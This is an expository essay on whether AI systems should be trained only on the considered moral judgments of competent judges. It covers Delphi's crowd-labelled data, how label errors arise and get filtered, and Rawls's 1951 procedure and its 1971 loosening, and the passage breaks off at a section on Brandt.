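# Training AI only on the considered judgments of competent moral judges

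## Moral labels and the errors they can contain

Some AI systems learn about right and wrong by learning to predict people's verdicts on short descriptions of acts. A moral label is a verdict, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", given to a described act in order to train or grade an AI system. The annotator is whoever supplies the label, usually a person but sometimes a model.

Annotators make mistakes, and an obvious response is to keep only the good labels. John Rawls proposed a similar filter in 1951, when he suggested that ethics should start only from verdicts that competent people give calmly, with the facts known and nothing personal at stake. But it is hard to tell which labels are good, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to moral questions.

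### One label from start to finish

Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere built Delphi to predict people's moral verdicts. Most of its training data come from a collection that Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Social Chemistry 101*. They gathered 104,000 one-line situations from an advice column, two Reddit forums and a set of short stories. They then had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) read a situation and write one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. They asked for the basics of acceptable conduct, as one would explain them to a five-year-old. One worker wrote, "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

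A worker, usually a different one, then split each rule into an action (running a blender at 5am) and a judgment (it's rude), and placed the judgment on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Rudeness belongs under "bad", the second-lowest step. This worker had to record what the rule's writer meant, even if they disagreed. They could express disagreement only through a separate question about what portion of people would probably agree with the rule, with answers from almost no one to over 90%. The label therefore records one worker's judgment as another interpreted it, and does not show whether either of them thought about it for long.

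Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, merged these labels with three other datasets into a bank of 1.7 million judgments. They used it to train a language model, Delphi, to take an action as input and output a class (positive, neutral or negative) with a short phrase such as "it's rude". The trained model could produce verdicts on acts that no one had labelled. It outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On labelled examples held out of training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model without that training.

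The 92.8% is a rate of agreement with annotators. When the annotators are wrong about an act, a model scores higher by repeating their mistake than by avoiding it. Jiang and colleagues accept this limit and present Delphi as a predictor of the judgments of a particular group, mostly educated white Americans, not as a source of "moral truth". Critics of an earlier version thought a disclaimer was not enough. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued that training a morality model on crowd judgments with no ethical framework rests on a category error. That objection seems right when people treat a prediction of what others approve of as a ruling on what is right, but it has less force when they use it only as a prediction.

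Moral labels are harder to spot in the training of current chatbots, because they are part of judgments about the quality of an answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two dominant forms of feedback for tasks where no one can check the answer mechanically. One is the preference rating, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers to the same request, and developers turn many such choices into a reward signal for further training. Suppose a user wants help hiding a leak from a house buyer, and one answer drafts the evasive sentence while the other recommends telling the buyer. Choosing between them is a moral judgment, but the dataset may record only which answer won, not whether honesty, tone or length decided it. The other form is the rubric, a list of weighted written criteria. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted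 results add up to the reward (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also covers constitutions, which are general statements of principle from which criteria for a particular request can be derived. With a rubric, someone makes the moral judgment when writing a criterion, so one person's misjudgment affects every answer that the rubric scores.

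How researchers ask for a judgment also greatly affects how reliable experts appear. Yang and colleagues constructed legal drafts at three levels of quality and had one pool of practising attorneys assess them both by pairwise choice and by rubric. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than rubrics did (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150) and took less than half the time. These were judgments of legal work, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ethics.

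### How a label goes wrong

An independent error is a mistake that one annotator makes and most others do not, so it shows up as disagreement. When most annotators make a mistake in the same direction, the error is shared and shows up as agreement. The common causes of bad labels divide roughly as follows.

| Cause | Everyday example | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Someone means to click "acceptable" for returning a lost wallet and hits "wrong" | Independent |
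| Haste | Someone condemns hiding a party from a sister and misses the word "surprise" | Independent |
| Missing facts | Someone condemns a driver for using a disabled bay, not knowing that he has a permit | Independent if other annotators know about the permit |
| Strong emotion | Someone whose partner has just been unfaithful labels lunch with an ex "very bad" | Independent |
| Self-interest | A landlord labels keeping a tenant's deposit over a scuffed wall "acceptable" | Independent in a mixed group |
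| Common prejudice | Nearly everyone in a town judges a mother who works far from home more harshly than a father who does the same | Shared |

The right-hand column shows only tendencies, because detecting an error depends on whether the other annotators were exposed to the same cause. If the description leaves out the permit, every annotator lacks the same fact and the error is shared. A panel of landlords will agree about deposits because they share an interest, and anger spreads through a whole population after a notorious crime.

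Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a formal version of the sorting. They write the error in a single label as a sum:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j is the difficulty of item j, ρ_i is a stable tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is a passing lapse by that annotator on occasion t. Someone who accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but denies it on another occasion, has had a lapse. Someone without medical knowledge who twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D, which a better-informed colleague twice accepts, shows a stable tendency. The item term covers sentences like "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which even careful readers can misread.

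Asking the same person twice exposes lapses, and comparing people exposes stable differences between them, but neither helps much with an item that misleads everyone in the same way. Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. They had no independent answer key, so they took the consensus label as the truth and counted departures from it as errors. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of such an error. But wherever the consensus was mistaken, this method marked annotators who agreed with it as correct and anyone who had the right answer as wrong. That may be acceptable for sentence pairs, but moral consensus has been less reliable.

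Delphi offers some evidence that shared errors reach a trained model. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those concerning economic groups such as poor and homeless people. Some of these contradictions may not be moral errors, because "have the right" can be read as describing how the world is. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, the share contradicted fell to 0.2%. They attributed the remaining contradictions mainly to deep-seated biases in the data.

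Some errors also do more harm than others. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats a label that lands in the category next to the true one as generally less harmful than a label further off. A prejudice that turns "acceptable" into "wrong" for a whole class of people does much more harm than calling the blender "very bad" when it is only "bad", and it recurs in every item where those people appear.

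### Selecting, combining and correcting

An operator can improve labels from fallible annotators by filtering, voting or correction. A filter is a rule that decides which judgments to keep. In the scuffed-wall example, an operator who knows that the annotator is a landlord can drop his label. With voting, the operator keeps his label, but the other annotators can outvote him. With correction, the operator keeps him as an annotator but replaces his label with an estimate of what he would have said with more time, more facts or no deposits to lose.

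Majority voting reduces independent errors. If three annotators choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the majority is right about 90% of the time, and more annotators would raise that further. If all three make the same mistakes on the same items, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and adding similar annotators doesn't help. Correction could in principle remove an error that everyone shares, but only if whoever estimates the error knows its direction.

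Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) built two simple filters for moral labels in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*. The labels record which moral concern a text expresses, such as harm or cheating, rather than whether an act is wrong. One filter discards the texts on which annotators disagree most, and the other discards individual labels that don't match the labels on similar texts. Some of the labels such filters target are clearly mistakes, such as "degradation" for the slogan "no justice, no peace". Other cases are less clear. One tweet welcomed the arrest of six officers over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in Baltimore police custody, and its labels depended on whether the annotators sided with the police.

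Discarding out-of-line labels improved a classifier's accuracy on all three of the researchers' datasets, while discarding contested texts clearly helped on only one. However, the researchers filtered the data before setting aside the test set, so the test labels had been filtered too. The improvement therefore shows that the remaining labels were easier to predict from one another, but not that they were right. If all the annotators shared a prejudice, their labels would agree with each other and with the labels on similar texts, and both filters would keep them.

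Filtering by agreement also throws away honest differences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two chatbot preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. The paper adds that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into a single consensus label. A developer who receives such a dataset cannot see the disagreement, so even independent errors become hard to find.

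A filter on moral judgments can act only on what its operator can observe, such as disagreement, answering times, test scores and declared interests. Labels alone do not reveal when a whole group makes the same error, but the cause of a shared error is sometimes visible. For example, an operator who notices that every annotator is a landlord can recruit tenants. A filter on the conditions of judgment, which is the kind Rawls had in mind, might therefore catch shared errors that a filter on agreement must miss. It can catch the most harmful errors only if they come from conditions that anyone can check.

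### What "error" means for a moral label

Someone who believes in moral truth would call a label an error if its verdict is false, no matter who accepts it or how firmly. Others prefer to judge a person's verdicts by that person's own settled standards, so they would call a label an error if its author would reject it after careful reconsideration.

Chew and colleagues built the second standard into an alternative model, which they illustrate with annotators judging whether remarks are offensive. If one person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another does not, and both later stand by their answers, neither has made an error. But an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive and fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss" has made an error by her own standard. The choice of standard changes where the errors appear. In the sentence-pair data, the same four annotators had reviewed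 their own labels two months later. Error rates measured against consensus varied more between items than between annotators, while error rates based on the labels annotators later rejected varied a great deal between annotators and hardly at all between items.

Disagreement with the consensus, the usual test for label errors in machine learning, doesn't establish moral error in either sense, because a majority can be wrong about the moral truth and a dissenter can be faithful to her own standards. The two senses differ most over common prejudice. The townspeople who judge the working mother more harshly than the father may also believe that parents have equal duties, in which case their label conflicts with their own standards. If they don't believe this, and wouldn't come to believe it on reflection, the label is not an error in the second sense. Someone who believes in moral truth can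 still call it an error, but then has to explain how the person choosing the labels would know that it is one.

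## 1951: Rawls defines the competent judge and the considered judgment

Philosophers tried to identify trustworthy moral judgments long before anyone wanted to train AI on them. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick set four conditions for treating a moral proposition as self-evident. Its terms must be clear, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must not conflict with other accepted propositions, and nobody whose judgment is as good as one's own may deny it. He thought ethics especially needed reflection because people easily mistake strong feelings and familiar customs for moral insight. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, trusted moral convictions more. He treated those of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science, and would reject one only if it conflicted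 with others that stood up better to reflection. Roderick Firth set a much higher standard. As Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth took "this is right" to mean that an ideal observer who knew every non-ethical fact would react to the act in a certain way. Firth accepted that any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God". He published in 1952, a year after Rawls, but the idea has older roots in Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined, well-informed bystander with no stake in the outcome.

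Rawls wanted judges who were real people and whom others could identify without first agreeing on any moral question. Firth's observer is hypothetical. Ross's thoughtful people exist, but he also called them "the best people" and gave no test for recognising them.

Rawls described the competent judge and the considered judgment in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, this was his first published article and grew out of part of his 1950 doctoral dissertation. Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide, at least in some cases, which of several conflicting interests should come first. Most moral philosophers of the time were asking other questions, such as whether words like "good" refer to anything. Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, describes the article as replacing that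 question with whether a rational and reliable procedure can produce moral judgments.

Rawls modelled his procedure on the study of inductive logic. Philosophers look for the rules for weighing evidence by studying which conclusions careful people find credible on given evidence, and he proposed to look for moral principles in a similar way. An investigator first selects competent judges, then the judgments they make under good conditions, then looks for principles that would yield the same verdicts, and then tests those principles.

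### Who counts as a competent judge

Rawls sets four requirements for a competent judge. First, the judge needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls assumes that ordinary people have as much moral insight as brilliant ones. Second, the judge must know the particular facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions.

Competent judges must also be reasonable, and Rawls lists habits by which other people can recognize this. Reasonable people form their beliefs by the ordinary standards of evidence. They look for reasons on both sides of a moral question and will reconsider an opinion when someone offers new facts or arguments. They also try to know their own biases and allow for them, without assuming that bias will inevitably decide their judgments.

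Finally, the judge needs a sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. Experience is the most direct source. Someone who has faced eviction knows something about the value of a secure home that a lifelong owner may not. Nobody has lived every kind of life, so judges must also imagine interests they haven't experienced, and they must not assume that their own preferences measure what a thing is worth to others. They should give each interest the same care they would give it if it were their own.

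Rawls admits that these tests are vague and will leave some people unclassified. He proposes relying on clear cases, people whom others already call reasonable or impartial and would want as judges if their own interests were at stake.

Rawls deliberately left the judge's beliefs about right and wrong out of this description, because he wanted to be able to argue that a principle is reasonable on the grounds that competent judges' decisions agree with it. Suppose an investigator counted people as competent only if they believed that one must keep a promise whatever the consequences. Their verdicts would agree with that principle, but the agreement would be no evidence for it, because the investigator had chosen them for believing it. Ben-Moshe notes the same constraint on ideal observer theories, which cannot define the right conditions for judging as the ones that produce right answers.

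Rawls therefore looked for qualities that help people find things out in any subject, and added the habits of sympathy that people believe fair decisions require. He contrasted this approach with ideologies, in which only one race, class or institution is thought to know what is just, based on traits that have no known connection with gaining knowledge.

The rule against choosing judges by their verdicts is hard to follow. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, tests it on the Athens of Pericles, where people who seemed sensible by any ordinary measure accepted, and even required, class distinctions that many modern readers reject. Rawls's rule forbids calling these Athenians incompetent because their verdicts are repugnant. A critic has to find some other failing, such as ignorance or a lack of sympathy, without inferring it from the verdicts. Alican doubts that critics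 will always find one. He points out that economists and lawmakers disagree about whether the state should provide welfare or leave matters to the market, and that nothing in their choice shows either side to be incompetent.

An operator who drops annotators because their moral labels look wrong faces the same difficulty. The remaining labels will look better to the operator, but they cannot independently support the operator's moral views.

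### Which of their judgments count

Competent people still judge badly when they are frightened, misinformed or personally involved. Rawls therefore adds seven conditions on the judgment itself, and calls a judgment that meets all of them a considered judgment.

| Condition | What it guards against | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Fear | Mostly, by finding out who could punish the judge |
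| The judge does not stand to gain from the verdict | Partiality | Partly: money and family ties leave traces, but private hopes may not |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a common one that is not especially difficult | Unfamiliarity with the problem | Yes, apart from borderline cases |
| Careful inquiry came first, and everyone concerned had a fair hearing | Ignorance of the facts | Yes, if someone kept a record |
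| The judge feels certain | Confusion and half-formed views | Only by asking the judge |
| Competent judges elsewhere and at other times decide similar cases the same way | Lapses and individual quirks | Yes, by comparing verdicts, though someone must decide which cases are similar |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | Circular argument | Only by asking the judge |

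Rawls's condition on gain covers only what the judge would get in an "immediate and personal" way. It disqualifies a landlord from ruling on the deposit for his own flat, but it doesn't clearly stop him from ruling on another landlord's, even though landlords as a group benefit when one of them wins such a case. Rawls has to rely on the judge's general competence to correct for that kind of bias, particularly the habit of allowing for one's own leanings.

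A fair hearing for "all concerned" also depends on who counts as concerned. Ben-Moshe raises this problem for Smith's impartial spectator. A spectator can apply a society's standards fairly, knowing all the facts, and still leave out people whom that society does not regard as relevant. Someone checking the record of such a hearing could miss the omission, because every recognised party would have spoken.

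Rawls excluded all hypothetical cases. He wanted judgments people make while trying to settle problems they know and have had a chance to think about. Someone who has shared a kitchen for years has probably thought about who should clean it and seen what happens when the work is divided unfairly. Fewer people have given that kind of thought to the case Ross used against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Ross imagined that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person while breaking it would produce 1,001 for another, with all other effects equal. He was confident that such a small gain would not justify breaking the promise. Many readers will agree, but their verdict would not count as evidence under Rawls's 1951 conditions.

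Excluding invented cases makes it harder to tell which feature the judges responded to, because real disputes differ in many ways at once, while an invented pair can differ in only one. Rawls's conditions would also exclude many moral labels, including those used to train Delphi, because a crowdworker who reads about someone using a blender at 5am has no actual dispute to settle and no neighbour to hear from. Even so, Delphi's developers later drew on Rawls's article.

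Rawls requires considered judgments to be "intuitive", meaning that the judge did not reach them through the conscious and systematic use of ethical principles, as far as introspection can reveal. An intuitive judgment may still follow a long inquiry, and the judge may even use a common-sense rule such as that people ought to keep their promises. The requirement matters more for the later argument, which tests principles against these judgments, than for the accuracy of the judgments themselves. If a utilitarian settled a dispute by adding up the benefits on each side, the result could well be correct, but it could not support utilitarianism, because the judge would have given it however wrong it seemed.

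A person who grew up with a doctrine and no longer notices applying it would therefore pass. Sidgwick worried about this. He noted that people often see at a glance what is polite or honourable as clearly as they see what is right, and realise only on reflection that custom is the final authority on such matters. He suspected that everyone's moral code contains some rules of this kind. He recommended careful reflection, but did not think it gave complete protection.

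The stability condition shapes the results more than any other. Rawls imagines similar cases that a third of competent judges decide one way and a third the opposite way, while the rest do not know what to say. He counts none of these verdicts as considered judgments, because he thinks it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it. Sidgwick had similarly concluded that if another person denies what I affirm, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in their mind than in mine, I should be neutral for the moment.

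O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* defends this reliance on agreement, arguing that any method has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point. Alican is less comfortable with it. If near-unanimity is part of the definition, it makes no sense to ask whether considered judgments vary across cultures, so he coins the term "sensible moral judgment" for a verdict that meets the other six conditions and clearly can vary. He suspects that very few of the sensible judgments that matter would win agreement from nearly all competent judges at all times and places. If so, the procedure could justify little beyond what people already widely accept.

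That reading may be too demanding, since Rawls required agreement to hold only "by and large" and expected to make progress in one limited area of ethics at a time. But even under the milder condition, if a lone judge who is competent by Rawls's definition sees past a common prejudice, her verdict does not count as a considered judgment because the other judges do not share it. The agreement filters that researchers have since applied to moral labels have the same weakness.

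### From verdicts to principles

A considered judgment states only that, given the facts and the interests in conflict, one interest should come before the others, and it includes no reasons. The next task is to find what Rawls calls an explication of a group of these judgments. This is a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same cases to reach the verdict already given in each case.

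Training a model to predict moral labels is a similar exercise, but Rawls's principles must be in ordinary language that an average competent person can understand and apply. There should also be few of them, since anyone could match the verdicts by writing a separate rule for each case. To show that an explication fails, a critic has to produce a considered judgment it contradicts or a case on which it gives no answer.

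Rawls says that an explication does not analyse the meaning of moral words or explain what causes people to judge as they do. The principles can fit the judgments equally well whether the judges are perceiving moral facts or expressing attitudes from their upbringing. This let Rawls avoid the disputes that occupied his contemporaries. But it also meant he needed further tests, because a good fit alone could not show whether he had found principles of justice or only an accurate summary of one society's habits.

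Rawls offered seven principles of justice as a first attempt. Among other things, they require a judge to assess all claims by the same standards and to start with a presumption in favour of each. A judge may deny one claim for the sake of another only with evidence that the two would directly and substantially interfere. Rawls hoped the principles would prove to be a satisfactory explication, but he had not gathered verdicts from competent judges and fitted the principles to them. He illustrated them with the Inquisition, which justified persecuting heretics by arguing that their teaching increased the number of the damned. No evidence supported that belief, so by his principles the persecution was unjust.

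Rawls chose freedom of thought as his example because moralists and jurists had already reached a settled view on it. The example therefore shows that his principles can reproduce an accepted answer, but not that they can settle an open question. The way he selected his judges may also have influenced the result. A competent judge must be willing to base beliefs on inductive evidence, so an inquisitor who put revelation first might not have qualified. Rawls did not select judges by their moral principles, but a requirement about evidence can still favour some moral outlooks over others.

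### When a principle overturns a judgment

Rawls set four tests of whether a principle is reasonable. He doubted that any principle would pass all of them completely and treated success on each as a matter of degree.

1. The principle helps to explicate the considered judgments of competent judges.
2. Competent judges come to accept it freely, after open discussion and after comparing it with their own considered judgments.
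3. It resolves existing disputes and difficult new cases in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable.
4. When it conflicts with some of their considered judgments, the judges feel on reflection that those judgments are mistaken and the principle is not.

Rawls argues that a principle fitting many people's verdicts on many cases is better than one that a person invents alone, because individual leanings tend to cancel out. Majority voting on labels relies on the same reasoning, and neither method removes leanings that most people share. Rawls also tests principles on disputes and new cases, much as scientists test whether a theory predicts facts nobody knew when it was proposed. His example is punishment, which had long troubled moral philosophers. If principles drawn from easy cases could settle it, the procedure would do more than repeat what people already agreed on, although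 the judges would still have to agree on the result.

The last test lets a principle overturn the judgments it came from. Rawls's example is that competent people often think less of others for traits they could not have changed. Everyone who knows a certain man might blame him for his timidity, for instance, although he has been timid since childhood and no choice of his could have changed that. They know him well, have nothing to fear or gain, feel certain, and agree with one another. Then someone reminds them of a rule they also accept, that nobody deserves moral condemnation for a trait that no choice of theirs could have changed. Rawls thinks that people in this position will frequently keep the rule and withdraw the blame.

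Rawls concludes that considered judgments, though more reliable than any one person's opinions, may still contain "deviations, or confusions". This is a large concession, because a mistake can then pass every condition in the table. It also shows how the procedure might remove a shared error without waiting for a dissenter, if the error conflicts with a principle that the same judges hold more firmly. The townspeople, for example, could correct their harsh verdict on the working mother if they also believed that parents have equal duties.

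However, in this procedure the principle comes from the same people's judgments. If prejudice affects nearly everything the townspeople think about women, the principles that fit their judgments will give mothers and fathers different duties. Their harsh verdict on the mother will then agree with their principles, and they will have no reason to reconsider it. The test is therefore better at finding a mistake confined to one part of morality than one that affects all of it.

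Rawls gives no formula for deciding whether to give up the principle or the judgment when they conflict. The judges compare the two and see which feels wrong on reflection. He would like them to explain any judgment they discard, for example by a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias, but he does not require it. Someone attached to a theory could abuse that freedom by dismissing every judgment that conflicts with the theory as a confusion. This is harder to do because the principle must already have passed the other three tests, and because the decision belongs to competent judges in general, not to the theory's author.

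Ross had given theory less authority than Rawls did. He reported that he had tried to stop believing that promises bind people apart from their good effects, and could not. He thought it absurd to ask people to abandon what they actually apprehend because a theory requires it. The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound, because Rawls also lets a principle override a judgment only when the judges are convinced. In 1971 he developed this mutual adjustment of principles and judgments into the method of reflective equilibrium, and he also relaxed the conditions on judgments.

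### A dispute over Christmas Day

A dispute over holiday leave shows how the parts fit together. A hospital ward can give only one of three nurses Christmas Day off. Nora and Ines each have a small child at home. Peter has no children, but he thinks he should have priority because he has worked on the ward for twenty years.

The ward's own manager would be a poor judge, because she wants the day off and will have to work with whoever loses. A manager from another ward has neither problem. She has worked many Christmases, knows how rotas operate, and is willing to change her mind. She hears from all three nurses and checks that none of them had the day off last year. She decides that the two parents come before Peter and that only a random draw can fairly decide between them. She feels sure of this and did not derive it from a theory of fairness. If competent people have generally decided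 similar cases the same way, her verdict is a considered judgment.

Rawls's principles lead to the same answer. A judge has to look for a way to secure both interests before sacrificing one to the other, so Nora and Ines should share the day if the ward can split the shift. If it can't, the judge ranks their claims by the needs, wants or likings that the good would satisfy. A free Christmas Day mainly satisfies the wish to spend it with family, and the manager thinks this wish is strongest in the parents of small children. Length of service has no bearing on it. Rawls's own example of such an irrelevant trait, in claims for food, is the number of letters in a person's surname. Nora and Ines have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, so Rawls would have them draw cards. A high card gives neither of them a better claim, but both have the same chance of drawing it.

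One match between verdict and principle proves little. The same principles would have to fit verdicts on many other disputes, and competent people would have to accept them after debate. The principles would also have to work in new situations. If a Muslim nurse who cared little about Christmas joined the ward, the principles would rank her claim to that day lower and her claim to Eid higher, and most people would probably find that fair.

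The manager could now justify her decision to Peter by going through the procedure in reverse. She would show him that the principles support her decision and then that they pass the tests. If he still objected, she could ask why anyone would prefer verdicts given in ignorance or under pressure. Rawls thought justification had to stop there, and that the justification of inductive logic stops at the same point.

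The case would be harder if most competent managers had put Peter first because they thought long service deserved a reward. That verdict conflicts with the principle of ranking claims by need. The managers might change their minds once someone points out the conflict, particularly if they notice that they are all long-serving staff themselves. Or they might insist that a day off is partly a reward, in which case the principle would fail the test and need revision. The procedure doesn't determine in advance which of these will happen.

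Peter might also have a better complaint than seniority. Perhaps everyone has assumed that a nurse without children has less to go home to, when Christmas with his brother matters as much to him as Nora's matters to her. The managers gain nothing from this assumption, have listened to him, agree with one another, and feel certain. Ranking by need does not expose the mistake, because they also rank his need lowest. The best remaining safeguard is requiring a judge to imagine each interest as if it were her own, but an outsider would find it very hard to check whether she had done that well enough.

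## 1971 to 1990: Rawls loosens the filter and critics ask what it proves

Twenty years after his first article, Rawls dropped his tests for a competent judge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he assumes that anyone past a certain age with the necessary intellectual capacity develops a sense of justice under normal social circumstances. He compares this sense to a native speaker's ability to tell which sentences are grammatical. Speakers can do this without being able to state the rules they follow, and Rawls hopes to find the principles behind our sense of justice much as a linguist finds the rules of grammar.

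He still filters the judgments themselves, but less strictly.

| Matter | 1951 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Four requirements | Presumed |
| Fear | The judge will not suffer for the verdict | The judge is not upset or frightened |
| Gain | No immediate, personal gain | No gain "one way or the other" |
| Confidence | The judge feels certain | No hesitation or weak confidence |
| Motive | Part of being reasonable | A desire to judge correctly, or at least no desire not to |
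| Inquiry | Careful, with a fair hearing for everyone concerned | Only a general presumption that the judge was able to decide correctly |
| Agreement among judges | Required | Not mentioned |
| Subject | Real conflicts of interest | Anything from single cases to general convictions |

Rawls cites the 1951 article as his general guide, so he may have taken some of the missing conditions for granted. The remaining conditions form what later writers call a weak filter, because they remove judgments with an obvious source of error but don't require a positive reason to trust the rest. Kelly and McGrath argued in 2010 that this filter lets in plainly unreasonable judgments.

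The new conditions are harder to apply to other people, because Rawls dropped most of the ones an outsider could check. An outsider can still look into what the judge stands to gain, but has to take the judge's word that they were calm and confident. This matters much more to someone filtering strangers' labels than it did to Rawls, who was writing for readers examining their own convictions and said that, for the purposes of the book, only their views and his counted.

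When Rawls dropped the requirement that judges agree, he readmitted the lone judge who sees past a common prejudice, but also the lone crank, whom the 1951 conditions would have excluded.

Rawls now counts general convictions as evidence too. Fanselow, in a dissertation on moral intuitions, points out that the book's only concrete examples of considered judgments are the general claims that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Rawls wrote in 1974 that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". In 1951 he had kept principles out of the evidence so that the evidence could test them. Under the looser rule, a utilitarian's firm belief that people should always do the most good can be part of the evidence.

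Some philosophers thought that even this filter removed too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality and liberty, but has little confidence in those intuitions. The confidence condition would exclude them and keep the far-right commitments. Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that although people will probably give up weakly held judgments during reflection, that is no reason to exclude them beforehand. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, would drop the condition altogether.

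Fear and grief raise a similar problem, because they sometimes show people what matters. Fanselow takes up Michael DePaul's solution of discarding only the judgments a person made in conditions she herself considers misleading. This avoids imposing a theory of error on someone who has no reason to accept it, but it also lets a man who trusts his own anger keep every judgment he made while angry.

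### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls could loosen the filter because he relied more on later reflection to correct poor judgments. In this method, a person goes back and forth between her principles and her considered judgments, revising whichever she finds less convincing, until they fit together. Rawls called that state reflective equilibrium. His 1951 procedure already let a principle overturn a judgment, but only as the last of four tests. In 1971 he made this mutual adjustment the centre of the method.

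Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method, gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003). Many people at first believe that age, like race, should make no difference to who gets medical treatment. Then they consider more cases and notice that everyone ages, whereas people do not change race. A hospital that always favours younger patients will favour each person early in life and disfavour the same person later. Over whole lives, the policy need not leave one person worse off than another, whereas rationing by race would. Someone who finds this convincing gives up the judgment that rationing by age is as bad as rationing by race, though she may still oppose rationing by age for other reasons.

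An equilibrium is narrow if the person has only matched principles to her existing judgments and adjusted the judgments that didn't fit. Two people can each do this well, and one can end up a utilitarian and the other a libertarian. The result describes what each of them thinks, much as a grammar describes how someone speaks. But people also ask whether someone ought to have different morals, which they don't ask about a speaker's grammar.

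To reach a wide equilibrium, the person also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside the dispute. Theories of personal identity, for example, are relevant to age rationing. The policy looks fair because the person who loses at eighty is the one who gained at thirty. If people change so much over fifty years that this is barely true, the comparison with race becomes harder to dismiss. Rawls thought moral philosophy needed a wide equilibrium, but he admitted that nobody could examine every possible view and that he would compare his own with only a few familiar ones. He also left open whether there is only one equilibrium, and whether people's initial judgments affect which one they reach.

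### Hare and Singer: why count intuitions at all?

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who reviewed the book in 1973, argued that people's moral opinions can only be used to test theories about those opinions. If everyone in a town condemns divorce, that shows what the town believes, but not whether divorce is wrong. According to Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, Hare also objected that Rawls changes his theory wherever it conflicts with his convictions, so the finished theory is bound to agree with them. Readers who share those convictions then mistake their "cosy unanimity" for truth.

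Hare thought this also undermined the original position, Rawls's imagined agreement among people who do not know their own place in society. Rawls allowed himself to redesign the terms of the agreement if its results clashed with considered judgments, so in Hare's view it was a less independent argument for Rawls's principles than it looks. Rawls had argued in the book that any justification has to begin from something the parties already accept. Hare agreed that an argument could begin from shared facts, logic and people's interests, but he thought agreement on moral questions should come at the end.

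In 1974, Peter Singer asked why philosophers should not assume instead that most common moral judgments come from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or customs that once helped a group to survive. His *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) gives judgments about abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia as examples. Christianity dominated Western societies for nearly 2,000 years, and people who no longer accept its authority may still have intuitions absorbed from their parents and teachers.

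Intuitions like these can meet every condition Rawls set in 1971. A man who left the church decades ago may still feel sure that suicide is wicked, even though he is calm and confident, has nothing to gain, and wants to judge correctly. The conditions concern his state when he judges, but the error may come from his schooling forty years earlier. If his neighbours had the same schooling, they will agree with him, so the stricter conditions of 1951 might not have caught the error either.

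A religious origin does not make a judgment false, though. Many people also learned from religion not to steal. Singer's argument removes a reason to trust inherited judgments, but it doesn't show which of them are mistaken. Schmidt's *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge* reports that Singer contrasted Rawls's method with Sidgwick's, which starts from a few self-evident axioms, such as a principle of benevolence. Sidgwick knew that upbringing can also make an axiom seem self-evident.

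Singer also objected that the method makes moral validity relative. If two societies start from different considered judgments, each may reach its own equilibrium, and by the method's standard neither will be wrong. T. M. Scanlon, who later defended the method, replied that reaching an equilibrium carefully does not guarantee that a person is justified. He said that two people who reach different equilibria should find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. This helps when one of them overlooked an argument, but less when they diverged at the start and each still finds their own starting point obvious.

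### Brandt: coherent fictions

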